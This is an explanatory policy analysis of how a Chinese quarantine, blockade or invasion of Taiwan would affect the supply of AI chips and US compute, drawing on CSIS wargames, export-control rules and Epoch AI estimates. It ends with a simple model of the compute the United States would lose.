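# A Chinese Blockade of Taiwan and the US–China Competition in AI

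## The claim about Taiwan, chips and the AI race

Taiwan is an island with its own elected government, armed forces and currency, separated from the Chinese mainland by a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The People's Republic of China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based there, makes most of the processors used to train and run the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies design and buy most of those processors, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China.

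Some American analysts think these facts give China a motive for war. The United States is ahead of China in AI, and its lead depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. If Chinese leaders thought the lead was about to become permanent, they could try to end it with a blockade, a military operation to stop ships and aircraft reaching or leaving Taiwan. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, made this argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026. According to Newtalk's *美前眾議員指AI產業受台海關係牽動 籲加速對台軍售* (2026), a Taiwanese report of his article, he imagined a 2028 in which American AI development stops, data-centre construction freezes and markets collapse because Beijing has blockaded and then invaded Taiwan.

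Others accept that American AI depends on Taiwan but doubt that this gives Beijing a reason to attack. Sherry Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the AI race has raised the island's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted Taiwan long before the race began.

### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, because AI models require an enormous number of them. Making and deploying one takes five steps, and few companies do more than two.

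Engineers first design the circuits. Nvidia and AMD, both in California, do this for most of the market but own no factories to make the chips. Some AI developers now design chips too. OpenAI, for example, worked with the chip company Broadcom on one called Jalapeño.

A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others, then builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the disc. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines for the finest patterns. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC, the largest foundry, as the only one then working at the scale and precision required for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

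An AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data if it relied on ordinary memory, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it in South Korea. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, with connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. The AI chip cannot work until this step is complete. Server makers then mount the chips on boards, add power, cooling and networking, and ship the racks to data centres.

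The foundry and packaging steps are the most concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC began making chips at a plant in Arizona in early 2025, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out that those chips still had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging and back before American customers could have them. American chip companies also depend on many Taiwanese firms besides TSMC. Hsiao counts 150 Taiwanese suppliers behind Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system, and names two packaging firms and three server makers that AMD's competing system relies on.

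Gallagher says TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors and 60% of all semiconductors. The second figure looks like TSMC's share of the foundry market alone, which excludes companies that mostly make their own chips, such as Intel and the memory makers. Digi24's *Alianța care decide viitorul AI și echilibrul tehnologic global*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, also puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips above 90%, and adds that Taiwanese companies assemble about 90% of AI servers. The server figure counts companies by nationality, and several of them run large plants in Mexico and the United States. A blockade would therefore not directly stop all of that assembly, although the plants would soon run short of chips.

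### Taiwan's status and what the United States has promised

In 1949 the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic. The defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, where it remains, and the island has since become a democracy. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. Few states recognise the government in Taipei, and the United States stopped doing so in 1979, when it moved its embassy to Beijing. The United States says it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Its diplomats chose that word because it does not mean agreement.

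In 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and to maintain its own capacity to resist the use of force against the island. The act does not commit the United States to fight, and American presidents have generally declined to say whether they would, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Chinese leaders therefore have to plan for American intervention, while Taiwanese leaders cannot count on it if they provoke a war by declaring formal independence. Joe Biden said several times as president that US forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said the policy had not changed.

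Powers-Riggs and Bresnick attribute the peace so far to the possibility of American intervention and to Beijing's hope that the Taiwanese would one day accept a political settlement. They think both have weakened. The Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, the military balance has moved in China's favour, and Americans are tired of foreign wars. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has also ordered his armed forces to be capable of invading by 2027, though this does not necessarily mean he has decided to invade.

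### The export controls of October 2022

Until 2022, a Chinese company could order advanced chips from TSMC or buy them from Nvidia with few obstacles, unless the US government had restricted it by name. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, changed this with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From 7 October of that year, the rule required a licence to send China high-performance chips, computers containing them, or equipment for making advanced chips. Any "U.S. person" supporting the production of advanced chips in China also needed a licence. Bureau staff were to start from a presumption of denial when reviewing most applications to export the high-performance chips.

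The controls also reach factories outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the American government claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC's plants depend on both, so a Chinese firm with an excellent chip design cannot simply have TSMC manufacture it, even though neither company is American.

The Bureau justified the controls by saying that Chinese forces were using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to speed up their decisions, and that the state was using it for surveillance. It also noted China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Successive rules have since extended the controls further down the supply chain. The latest came into force on 19 November 2026 and, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, covers data centres anywhere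 in the world that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the Bureau now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because it fears the chips will be sent on to China.

### The argument in six premises

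With this background one can write the argument for a Chinese attack out in full.

1. A decisive lead in AI is possible, meaning an advantage so large that the rival could not recover from it.
2. Such a lead depends on compute.
3. American compute depends on Taiwan.
4. Chinese leaders believe all of this.
5. They would rather use force than accept the lead.
6. A blockade would close the gap at a cost that they could bear.

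No country has yet gained a decisive lead in AI, so whether one is possible is a matter of forecasting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Wang, gives the usual account of how a country could gain one. AI systems take over AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and the country where this starts pulls away. By the paper's calculation, even a tenfold acceleration would fit ten years of development into one. At that pace, a country six months behind would lack what had once been five years of progress. Whether this could happen is a technical question about how much AI research AI systems can do unaided and whether the gains compound or run into other limits. Hsiao reports that most observers measure the present American lead in months, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared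 to narrow it in July 2026. Someone who expects progress to stay gradual could conclude from that gap that China will remain slightly behind but in contention.

The role of compute is easier to study, because researchers can compare models trained with more of it and less. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. This shows that compute matters across models of very different sizes, but not how large a cut would erase a lead of several months. The evidence from the Chinese company DeepSeek is mixed. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, its R1 model matched leading competitors with far fewer chips, but the company then had to delay a later model because it lacked compute.

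The claim that American compute depends on Taiwan is the best supported of the six, because one can count factories, shipments and data centres. But the dependence is on new chips. A blockade would not remove the installed stock, which is the AI chips already running in data centres. Someone could accept everything above about TSMC and still think the United States would stay ahead for a good while with the chips it already owns.

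What Chinese leaders believe is a different kind of question from whether the technical premises are true, and the evidence consists of speeches, party documents, budgets and industrial policy. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who take the danger seriously, find it debatable whether Xi expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) any time soon. He may think the talk of it is hype. The truth of the premises determines what a blockade would achieve, but it affects whether one happens only through what Chinese leaders believe. They could start a war over a decisive lead that they wrongly thought was near, but would have no such reason to if the lead were real and they had not noticed it.

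Even if they do believe it, force against Taiwan does not necessarily follow. Hendrycks and his co-authors assert that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but the responses they describe begin with spying, tampering with a rival's training runs and cyberattacks, and rise to missile strikes on data centres. On that account, one might well expect sabotage in Virginia or Texas sooner than warships around Taiwan. The relevant evidence is how Chinese governments have behaved when they feared falling behind, and what less drastic remedies they have now. Gallagher thinks the pressure could be enough to make Xi move against Taiwan. At an event in October 2026, as UDN's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球* reports, he said that if the United States were far ahead, this would be Xi's moment to stop it, because he might never catch up later. A month earlier Gallagher had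 called the American lead slim. The two remarks are consistent only if Xi expects a slim lead to grow quickly, so here too the argument depends on the forecast about AI research. Palantir's position as a major supplier to the Pentagon is also relevant when weighing Gallagher's argument.

Judging whether a blockade would benefit China requires calculations about chips as well as a military and economic judgement. Strategic ambiguity makes that judgement harder, because the most damaging outcome, war with the United States, depends on a decision that Washington has deliberately left open. *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cites a US intelligence assessment from March that an attack on Taiwan would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure. A blockade is less demanding than a landing, so the assessment does not settle whether a blockade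 would benefit China.

In a more modest version of the argument, AI adds to a motive that Beijing already has. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick defend this version, arguing that politics comes first in China's thinking about Taiwan and that fear of an American breakthrough could affect when its leaders act. This version depends much less on the fifth premise, since the AI lead no longer has to be worth a war by itself. But it is harder to test, because an attack launched for other reasons would look much the same.

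### Two meanings of "constrains"

People who reject the argument often reply that China needs Taiwan's chips too, and that this constrains it. The reply can mean two things.

The claim can mean that a blockade would physically deprive China of chips and tools. China still gets some of what the controls are supposed to stop. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes Nvidia processors reaching Chinese buyers through alleged smuggling networks in Southeast Asia. A stoppage in Taiwan would cut off that supply at its source. Chipmaking machines, however, come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and ships carrying them need not go near Taiwan. China would lose them only if those governments chose to cut them off in response. Trade figures, stockpiles and the output of Chinese factories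 are the evidence for the size of this loss.

The claim can also mean that the prospect of losing chips deters Beijing from imposing a blockade. This is the "silicon shield" idea, that Taiwan's role in chipmaking protects it from attack. Whether it does depends on what Chinese leaders expect to lose and how much they care. They might expect heavy damage to their own AI industry and accept it because American companies would suffer more, or because they value unification above any industry. They might also hold back for fear of a loss that would turn out to be small. An estimate of how many chips China would lose is therefore not enough to judge how strongly the prospect deters its leaders.

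Export controls still connect the two. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the shield is weakening because a blockade cannot deprive China of chips that Washington already withholds in peacetime. China may be weakening it too. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using overseas foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao takes this as a sign that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its factories, and she is probably right. But Gallagher's scenario requires only that the United States lose the use of those factories, and China would have less to lose by causing that if it had stopped ordering from TSMC.

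## What a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion would each stop

China could interfere with Taiwan's sea and air traffic in several ways, some of which would barely affect the supply of AI chips. Taiwan exports most of its finished chips by air, but nearly all the fuel for its power stations comes by sea. If Chinese forces stopped ships but let planes fly, chip exports could continue until the electricity ran short. If they closed the airspace, exports would stop on the first day, even if the chip factories ("fabs") still had power.

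Much of the detailed public work on these operations comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Its researchers distinguish a quarantine, which the coast guard leads and Beijing presents as law enforcement, from a blockade, which the armed forces lead. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is legally an act of war and a quarantine is not.

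### A customs quarantine

CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* describes a small quarantine and a large one. In the small one, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives shipping companies 48 hours to start filing declarations with Chinese officials before their ships enter Taiwanese ports. More than ten patrol ships then take up positions off Kaohsiung, the south-western port that handled about 57% of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. The island's largest terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) is nearby. Nearly 30 warships stay further out to deter interference. Over a week the Chinese crews search only one or two ships. If most companies comply, Beijing begins to reduce the force but keeps a considerable presence around Taiwan in the following weeks. The large quarantine covers the whole island out to 24 nautical miles and lasts more than two weeks.

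Neither version of the quarantine would disrupt chip production much. Cargo planes would still take off, and gas tankers would still dock if their owners had filed the right form. The fabs could run as long as fuel kept arriving by ship. CSIS thinks Beijing could consider the operation a considerable success if about three-quarters of shipping companies complied, because the purpose is to show that China sets the terms of Taiwan's trade.

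Beijing could also apply its rules to aircraft, or to particular goods. It has some reason to expect airlines to comply, since many, including American ones, did so when China declared an air defence identification zone over much of the East China Sea in 2013. Swift suggested that Beijing might justify a quarantine by alleging violations of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. Chinese officials could then require a permit for each shipment of AI chips, much as American officials require a licence for sales to China.

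Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, set out a scenario in 2026 in which Beijing controls traffic to and from Taiwan but allows chip exports to continue. American data centres would lose nothing at first, but their next delivery would depend on Chinese permission, which Beijing could threaten to withhold without firing at anyone. Such a quarantine would not slow American AI by itself, but it would give Beijing a way to do so later. Washington would face an awkward choice, because trying to break the quarantine might itself stop the chip shipments.

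The United States might hesitate to intervene against a quarantine. In a CSIS survey, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that US forces would do so.

The mild outcome depends on Taiwan and the shipping companies accepting the inspections. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a CSIS study based on wargames set in 2028, explored what would happen if Taiwan refused. In the mildest game, China used only its coast guard, maritime safety agency and militia of fishing boats, which boarded and seized ships without opening fire. Only 13% of the ships that tried to reach Taiwan got through, and by the ninth week electricity production had fallen below half its normal level. China came close to achieving the effect of a blockade with much the same forces it would use in a quarantine.

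The Maritime Executive's *China's Opening Salvo Against Taiwan Will Likely Be a Partial Blockade* describes another scenario, in which China's coast guard uses customs inspections to restrict Taiwan's energy imports. The title calls this a partial blockade, but CSIS would call it a quarantine. For the fabs, the name matters much less than whether gas and coal get ashore.

### A partial or full blockade

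The Chinese military has long prepared for a blockade. *Science of Campaigns*, a textbook that China's National Defense University published in 2006, describes a joint campaign by the navy, air force, missile forces and army to cut an enemy's economic and military links with the outside world. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, by Lin, Hart and colleagues, draws on such writings, tabletop exercises and surveys of experts to outline three versions of a blockade.

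In the fullest version of a blockade, China announces major live-fire exercises and then fires missiles at Taiwan's defences. Its forces close the air and sea around the island, pause after a week to offer negotiations, and resume the strikes if Taiwan holds out. Beijing is ready to continue for months. Two smaller versions leave the western half of the Taiwan Strait open to shipping and avoid strikes on the island. In one, submarines secretly lay mines at the entrances to the main ports. The other uses no mines, so Chinese crews have to stop each ship themselves. Lin and colleagues consider the full version the most plausible and the one without mines the least likely, because it would leave the blockading ships badly exposed if Taiwan or the United States fought back.

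A quarantine or a blockade would use limited force and close only part of the sea around Taiwan, but either could still do great harm. Lin and colleagues estimate that halving Taiwan's imports would be enough to do such harm, particularly if Beijing stopped most of the fuel. Every version they consider also includes a no-fly zone, which would immediately stop AI chips from leaving Taiwan and would also stop high-bandwidth memory from arriving. Without memory from South Korea, Taiwanese packaging plants could finish only as many AI chips as their stocks allowed. TSMC's Arizona plant would have trouble too if its chips still needed packaging in Taiwan.

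If flights stopped but the fabs kept their power and materials, finished processors would pile up in warehouses, and the companies could ship them when flights resumed. A month without flights would therefore delay deliveries to American buyers by roughly a month. Losing electricity would be worse, because it would ruin the silicon wafers still moving through the fab, where an advanced wafer spends about three months.

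Beijing might also leave some routes open for its own benefit. Cancian's team first assumed that any blockade would end trade between Taiwan and the mainland. Trade experts persuaded them otherwise, pointing out that Chinese factories use Taiwanese chips to make cars and appliances worth far more than the chips. The Union did something similar in the American Civil War, when it blockaded the South but let some cotton through to northern mills. In a partial blockade, chips could still reach Chinese customers while American customers received none.

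### How long the fabs could run

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Gas supplies almost half of Taiwan's electricity and coal another 30%. Gas is much harder to stockpile than coal because importers have to keep it liquid in insulated tanks at around minus 162 degrees Celsius.

Cancian's team used publicly reported stocks in their model: 12 days of gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. The oil adds little to the electricity supply, because Taiwan burns only about 1% of it to generate power. Private generators can burn more in an emergency, but they cannot replace the large power stations.

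Fabs need a lot of power, and TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. The fabs' other supplies are easier to deliver because the raw materials for chips are neither heavy nor bulky. Cancian's team thought production could continue without cargo ships if three conditions were met. The government would have to give the fabs priority for electricity and water. Aircraft would have to be able to carry the finished chips out. Civilian planes would need special permission to bring in some hazardous chemicals and gases, or military planes would have to carry them. Spare parts could also come by air. A no-fly zone would stop planes from taking chips out and bringing chemicals in, and the fabs might then run out of some chemical before they ran out of power.

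How much a power shortage reduces chip production depends heavily on which users lose power first. In the CSIS model, the government first asks everyone to save electricity and then orders them to. It cuts power early to steel, construction and consumer goods, and then to most other manufacturing, while the fabs keep their supply. When electricity falls to 40% of its normal level, chip and electronics makers lose 44% of their power so that homes can have a minimum. At 20%, they keep only 8% of what they used before, and nearly all production stops.

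The researchers made this choice, and Taiwan's government could make a different one. It might keep the fabs running longer, hoping that foreign customers would press Beijing to end the blockade. But that would mean taking power from homes and hospitals during a siege, and a government seems unlikely to do that for many weeks.

Cancian's team also modeled the worst case, in which nothing got through. Gas ran out by the third week and electricity fell to 73%. Chipmaking continued, but other manufacturers halved output as their materials ran short. In the ninth week, coal ran out, electricity fell to 24% and chip production stopped. With two extra weeks of fuel stored beforehand and a rationing plan, chip production did not fall to half until week 12, and most of the economy shut down in week 18.

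The eight weeks in the basic version are probably too long for Taiwan in 2026, because the model includes the island's last nuclear plant. That plant had supplied about 6% of generating capacity and closed in May 2025, as the researchers were finishing. In another version, with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, the fabs were down to about half their output by the third week, and most economic activity stopped in the seventh. Today's grid seems to lie between the two cases, since FDD puts gas at almost half of electricity. That suggests about two weeks of normal chipmaking, then a period of full or reduced output, and a shutdown between the seventh and ninth week.

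During those weeks, fabs would finish only chips they had started before the blockade. An advanced wafer takes about three months to process, so one started on the first day of a total blockade would still be unfinished when the power failed.

The disruption of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 threatened Taiwan's supply of both natural gas and helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Taiwan buys close to a third of its gas from Qatar, whose tankers have to pass through the strait, and Qatar also produces about a third of the world's helium. But ships from Australia and the United States could still reach Taiwanese ports, and buyers could look for replacement cargoes. A blockade would obstruct ships approaching Taiwan wherever their cargo came from. The Hormuz disruption is therefore useful evidence of how Taiwan copes with losing a supplier, but it provides little evidence of how long the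 island could last without any.

### What happened in the wargames

Some cargo would probably get through a blockade. Whether it was enough to keep the fabs running would depend on how much force each side was willing to use. Cancian's team ran 26 war games. In 21, the researchers fixed the level of force on each side and simulated 20 weeks of blockade, week by week. They worked out how many merchant ships were available, how many survived the crossing, and how the cargo affected Taiwan's economy. In the other five games, outside players, about 50 in all, could escalate or negotiate as they liked.

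In every game, ordinary shipping companies stayed away from Taiwan from the start. All the shipping experts the team interviewed expected commercial lines to obey Chinese warnings, and most charter contracts end insurance cover if major powers start fighting each other. Companies therefore unloaded Taiwan's goods in Japan, and ships under Taiwanese or American control carried them the rest of the way. The table gives the electricity results for six of the fixed games.

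| What China did | Who resisted | Electricity in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Boarded and seized ships | Taiwan, within its own waters | Below half by week 9 |
| Boarded and seized ships | Taiwan, attacking the boarders | Lowest point 61%; conditions normal by week 14 |
| Used submarines and mines | Taiwan, within its own waters | About 30% from week 8 |
| Used submarines and mines | Taiwan and US forces around the island | 100% from week 7 |
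| Openly attacked ships at sea | Taiwan and US forces around the island | Averaged about 80%, then 100% from week 13 |
| Also bombed Taiwan's power system | Taiwan and US forces around the island | Zero in week 5, never above 10% afterwards |

American intervention usually kept the fabs supplied with power unless China bombed the grid. In the last game in the table, cargo was arriving at normal levels by week 11, but Taiwan still could not generate the electricity to use it. When the researchers assumed a tougher grid and faster repairs, electricity never fell below 47% and fully recovered by week 20. Protecting power stations and transformers could matter as much for chip production as escorting ships.

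Supplying weapons without sending forces helped Taiwan much less. The team tested support modeled on US aid to Ukraine, giving Taiwan intelligence and more anti-submarine weapons. China lost 13 submarines instead of three, but Taiwan's imports and electricity hardly changed because it had too few ships and aircraft to use the weapons. Taiwan gained far more from arranging in advance to requisition merchant ships that Taiwanese companies own but register abroad.

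The five games with outside players showed that a blockade could be hard to keep limited. Naval forces exchanged fire in all five, and two grew into general war. Another ended with China and Japan agreeing to jointly escort merchant ships into Taiwan, which would let fuel in but give Beijing some control over the route. Teams often made small moves as signals that the other side misread.

These results are most useful for comparing one kind of blockade with another. A real conflict would not stay at one level of force for 20 weeks, nobody from China took part in the games, and the researchers did not try to predict when either side would give in. They modelled ships and electricity in far more detail than air freight. In games where the power came back, Taiwan would still have needed a way to export its chips. The ships returning empty to Japan could have carried them, since one container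 holds a great many chips, but those ships would have had to cross the same stretch of sea as the ships bringing fuel in.

### Why an invasion is different

In an invasion, the fabs might stop on the first day. Power cuts would ruin the wafers being processed, engineers might be unable to reach work, and flights would stop. Some of the damage could last for years. Cancian notes that building comparable fabs elsewhere could take a decade, whereas after a blockade that left the buildings and machines intact, production could resume once fuel and materials returned.

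Whether the invasion succeeded would make little difference to chip buyers. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023), an earlier CSIS study, simulated a Chinese landing 24 times. In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, but the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. If China took the island, it would still depend on foreign companies for the machines, parts and chemicals needed to keep the fabs running.

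Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, which is a fair measure of what is at risk if its fabs stop altogether. A quarantine that lets tankers and cargo planes through would stop almost none of that production, and the loss in a blockade would depend on the airspace, the fuel and how long the operation lasted. Writers on Taiwan and AI often mistakenly attribute the losses from an invasion to a quarantine, describing a Chinese coast guard operation and concluding that the world would lose the full 90%. In Mike Gallagher's scenario for 2028, Beijing first blockades Taiwan and then invades. The collapse he describes may be realistic for the invasion, but it does not show what a blockade alone would do.

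The error also matters for judging Beijing's motives. An invasion would do the most lasting damage to American AI, but it is also the most dangerous operation for China to attempt. A quarantine would carry less risk, but it would slow American AI only if Beijing then held up shipments of chips or fuel.

### What Chinese forces have practised

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has repeatedly rehearsed surrounding Taiwan since August 2022. That month it fired missiles into the waters around the island after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taipei. It held another large exercise in April 2023, after Taiwan's president travelled through the United States. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, reports that Chinese forces took four days to encircle the island in 2022 and two in 2023.

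China has also given its civilian agencies a larger role. During the 2023 tensions, maritime officials in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, announced "on-site inspections" of ships in the Taiwan Strait, although CSIS found no reports that any took place. In February 2024, two people on a Chinese boat died after a Taiwanese coast guard vessel chased and collided with it near Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island close to the mainland. China responded by increasing patrols and boarding a Taiwanese tourist boat to check its papers. In May, Chinese official media said China could extend this "Kinmen model" to the entire strait, according to CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*.

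About a week later, three days after the inauguration of Taiwan's president William Lai, the PLA began a two-day exercise called Joint Sword-2024A. Four coast guard ships sailed east of Taiwan and three to the south-west, and Chinese video showed crews surrounding a vessel and using water cannon. The PLA and coast guard held Joint Sword-2024B that October, after Lai's National Day speech. More drills followed in April and December 2025, and in December the PLA said it was practising a blockade of key ports.

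The coast guard's growing role suggests that Beijing wants the option of a quarantine, but does not show that it prefers one. The coast guard would also help enforce a blockade, and the PLA has practised for that too. A drill of a few days does not show that China could keep the same forces at sea for months while replacing crews and repairing ships. The drills could still give China an advantage at the start of a blockade. All three blockades that Lin and colleagues describe begin with live-fire exercises, and in one of them submarines lay mines before the blockade is announced.

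## How much computing power the United States would lose

The AI chips already installed in American data centres would keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, because the electricity, water and staff they need are in the United States. The loss would come from new chips not arriving. American computing power more than doubles every year, so after a year without deliveries, the country would have less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had.

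The loss is the difference between the computing power the United States would have under a blockade and what it would have had without one. It is zero on the first day, and how quickly it grows depends on how fast the US stock of computing power was growing and how much of the supply can continue without Taiwan.

### The installed stock and how fast it grows

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts a chip to this unit by dividing the number of simple calculations it can do per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either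 direction.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of another Epoch analysis, put it at 20.2 million by the end of March. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that customs records suggest 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, against about 10% in China. At 72%, the United States would have had roughly 14.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count of 500 large systems, put the American share at about 75%.

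Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad. The percentages for ownership and location are close only by coincidence.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's earlier estimate of faster growth. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the accounts.

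If chip sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, because chips from the last two years make up most of it. Recent figures fit this. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth of 2.6 times in a year for a comparison published in November 2026. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the American stock also grows 2.5 times a year, provided the United States keeps buying the same share of chips.

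### How much of the new supply comes from Taiwan

Some sources put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 90%, but Insurance Journal (2026) gives 62% for logic chips (the kind that do calculations), probably because it uses a wider definition of "most advanced".

The dependence is closer to total for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies three bottlenecks in making them: advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and a type of advanced packaging called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC supplies the packaging and nearly all of the wafers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that every AI customer works with TSMC, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). American companies could not avoid depending on TSMC by buying Google's chips instead of Nvidia's, since TSMC makes both.

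Server assembly would be much easier to keep going. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan exported $72.2 billion of AI servers to the United States, and Mexico exported more than $60.4 billion, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Mexico overtook Taiwan in May. Wiwynn, one of the Taiwanese companies expanding in Mexico, makes servers in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from Texas, according to the Dallas Fed.

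### What factories in the United States could supply

In October 2025 TSMC's first Arizona fab produced its first wafer for Blackwell, then Nvidia's main design for data centres. Jacobs's *TSMC produces first Nvidia Blackwell GPU in the US* reports that each Blackwell processor needs CoWoS packaging to join it to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so these wafers too go to Taiwan. They were still being sent there in December 2026, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

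A few of Nvidia's chips can avoid that trip. One example, according to a 2025 report reposted by SoylentNews, is the RTX Pro 6000, a card for workstations and servers. It doesn't need CoWoS because it has a single processor die (one piece of silicon) and uses ordinary graphics memory. Companies can use it to run AI models, but it is a poor substitute for the chips that train the largest ones.

American dependence on Taiwanese packaging should begin to ease in early 2028. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start production then in Peoria, near TSMC's Arizona site, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to have its first packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. New lines usually take months to reach full output, so Arizona wafers will probably keep going to Taiwan for some time after Amkor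 opens.

Packaging matters so much because even one fab could supply a lot of AI compute. TSMC originally planned for the first Arizona fab to produce 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest dies, and a Blackwell processor uses two. After defects, each wafer yields perhaps 25 processors, each with a little over twice the computing power of an H100. In a year, the fab could produce about 6 million processors, or nearly 14 million H100-equivalents, which is almost as much as the entire American stock in March 2026.

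This is a rough upper limit. Reaching it would require TSMC to stop making chips for Apple and AMD at the fab, and would take nearly 50 million stacks of memory. The memory might be easier to get than usual, because South Korean producers could no longer sell to packaging plants in Taiwan, and ships from Korea can reach the American west coast without going near the island. But until Amkor's packaging plant opens, American companies would have almost no way to turn the dies into working Blackwell chips, even if the fab made all of them.

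Intel is the most obvious alternative. It has advanced packaging plants in New Mexico, and its EMIB method competes with CoWoS. But EMIB connects the pieces differently, so engineers would have to redesign and test any product built for CoWoS. Intel can also make wafers. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that Intel's most advanced process, 18A, entered mass production in Arizona in 2025. Samsung is building two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer. Moving an AI chip from TSMC to either company would mean redoing much of its physical design, which usually takes more than a year. A company that had prepared a second version before the blockade could switch sooner.

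More chipmaking capacity is coming, but most of it will still be in Taiwan. TSMC's second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, using the newer 3-nanometre process. The company plans an eventual ten fabs and two packaging plants in the state, but TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that it has given no construction timetable for the latest expansion. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC will build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* reports that current projects would raise American capacity for chips of all kinds by about half by 2030, to only about 10% of world output.

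### The calculation

Call the American stock on the first day of the blockade 1, and call the stock it would have reached by some later date G. Without a blockade, the United States would have added G − 1. If only a fraction r of that new supply continues, the stock reaches 1 + r(G − 1). Dividing by G gives the share of its normal compute that the United States would have:

share = r + (1 − r)/G

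Assume that the US stock of computing power normally doubles every ten months and that a blockade cuts new supply to a tenth of normal. After 12 months, the stock would be 1.13 times its starting size instead of 2.3 times, or 49% of what it would have been without the blockade. After 24 months, when the stock would normally be 5.3 times its starting size, the share would be 27%. If 30% of new supply continued, the shares would be 60% after 12 months and 43% after 24.

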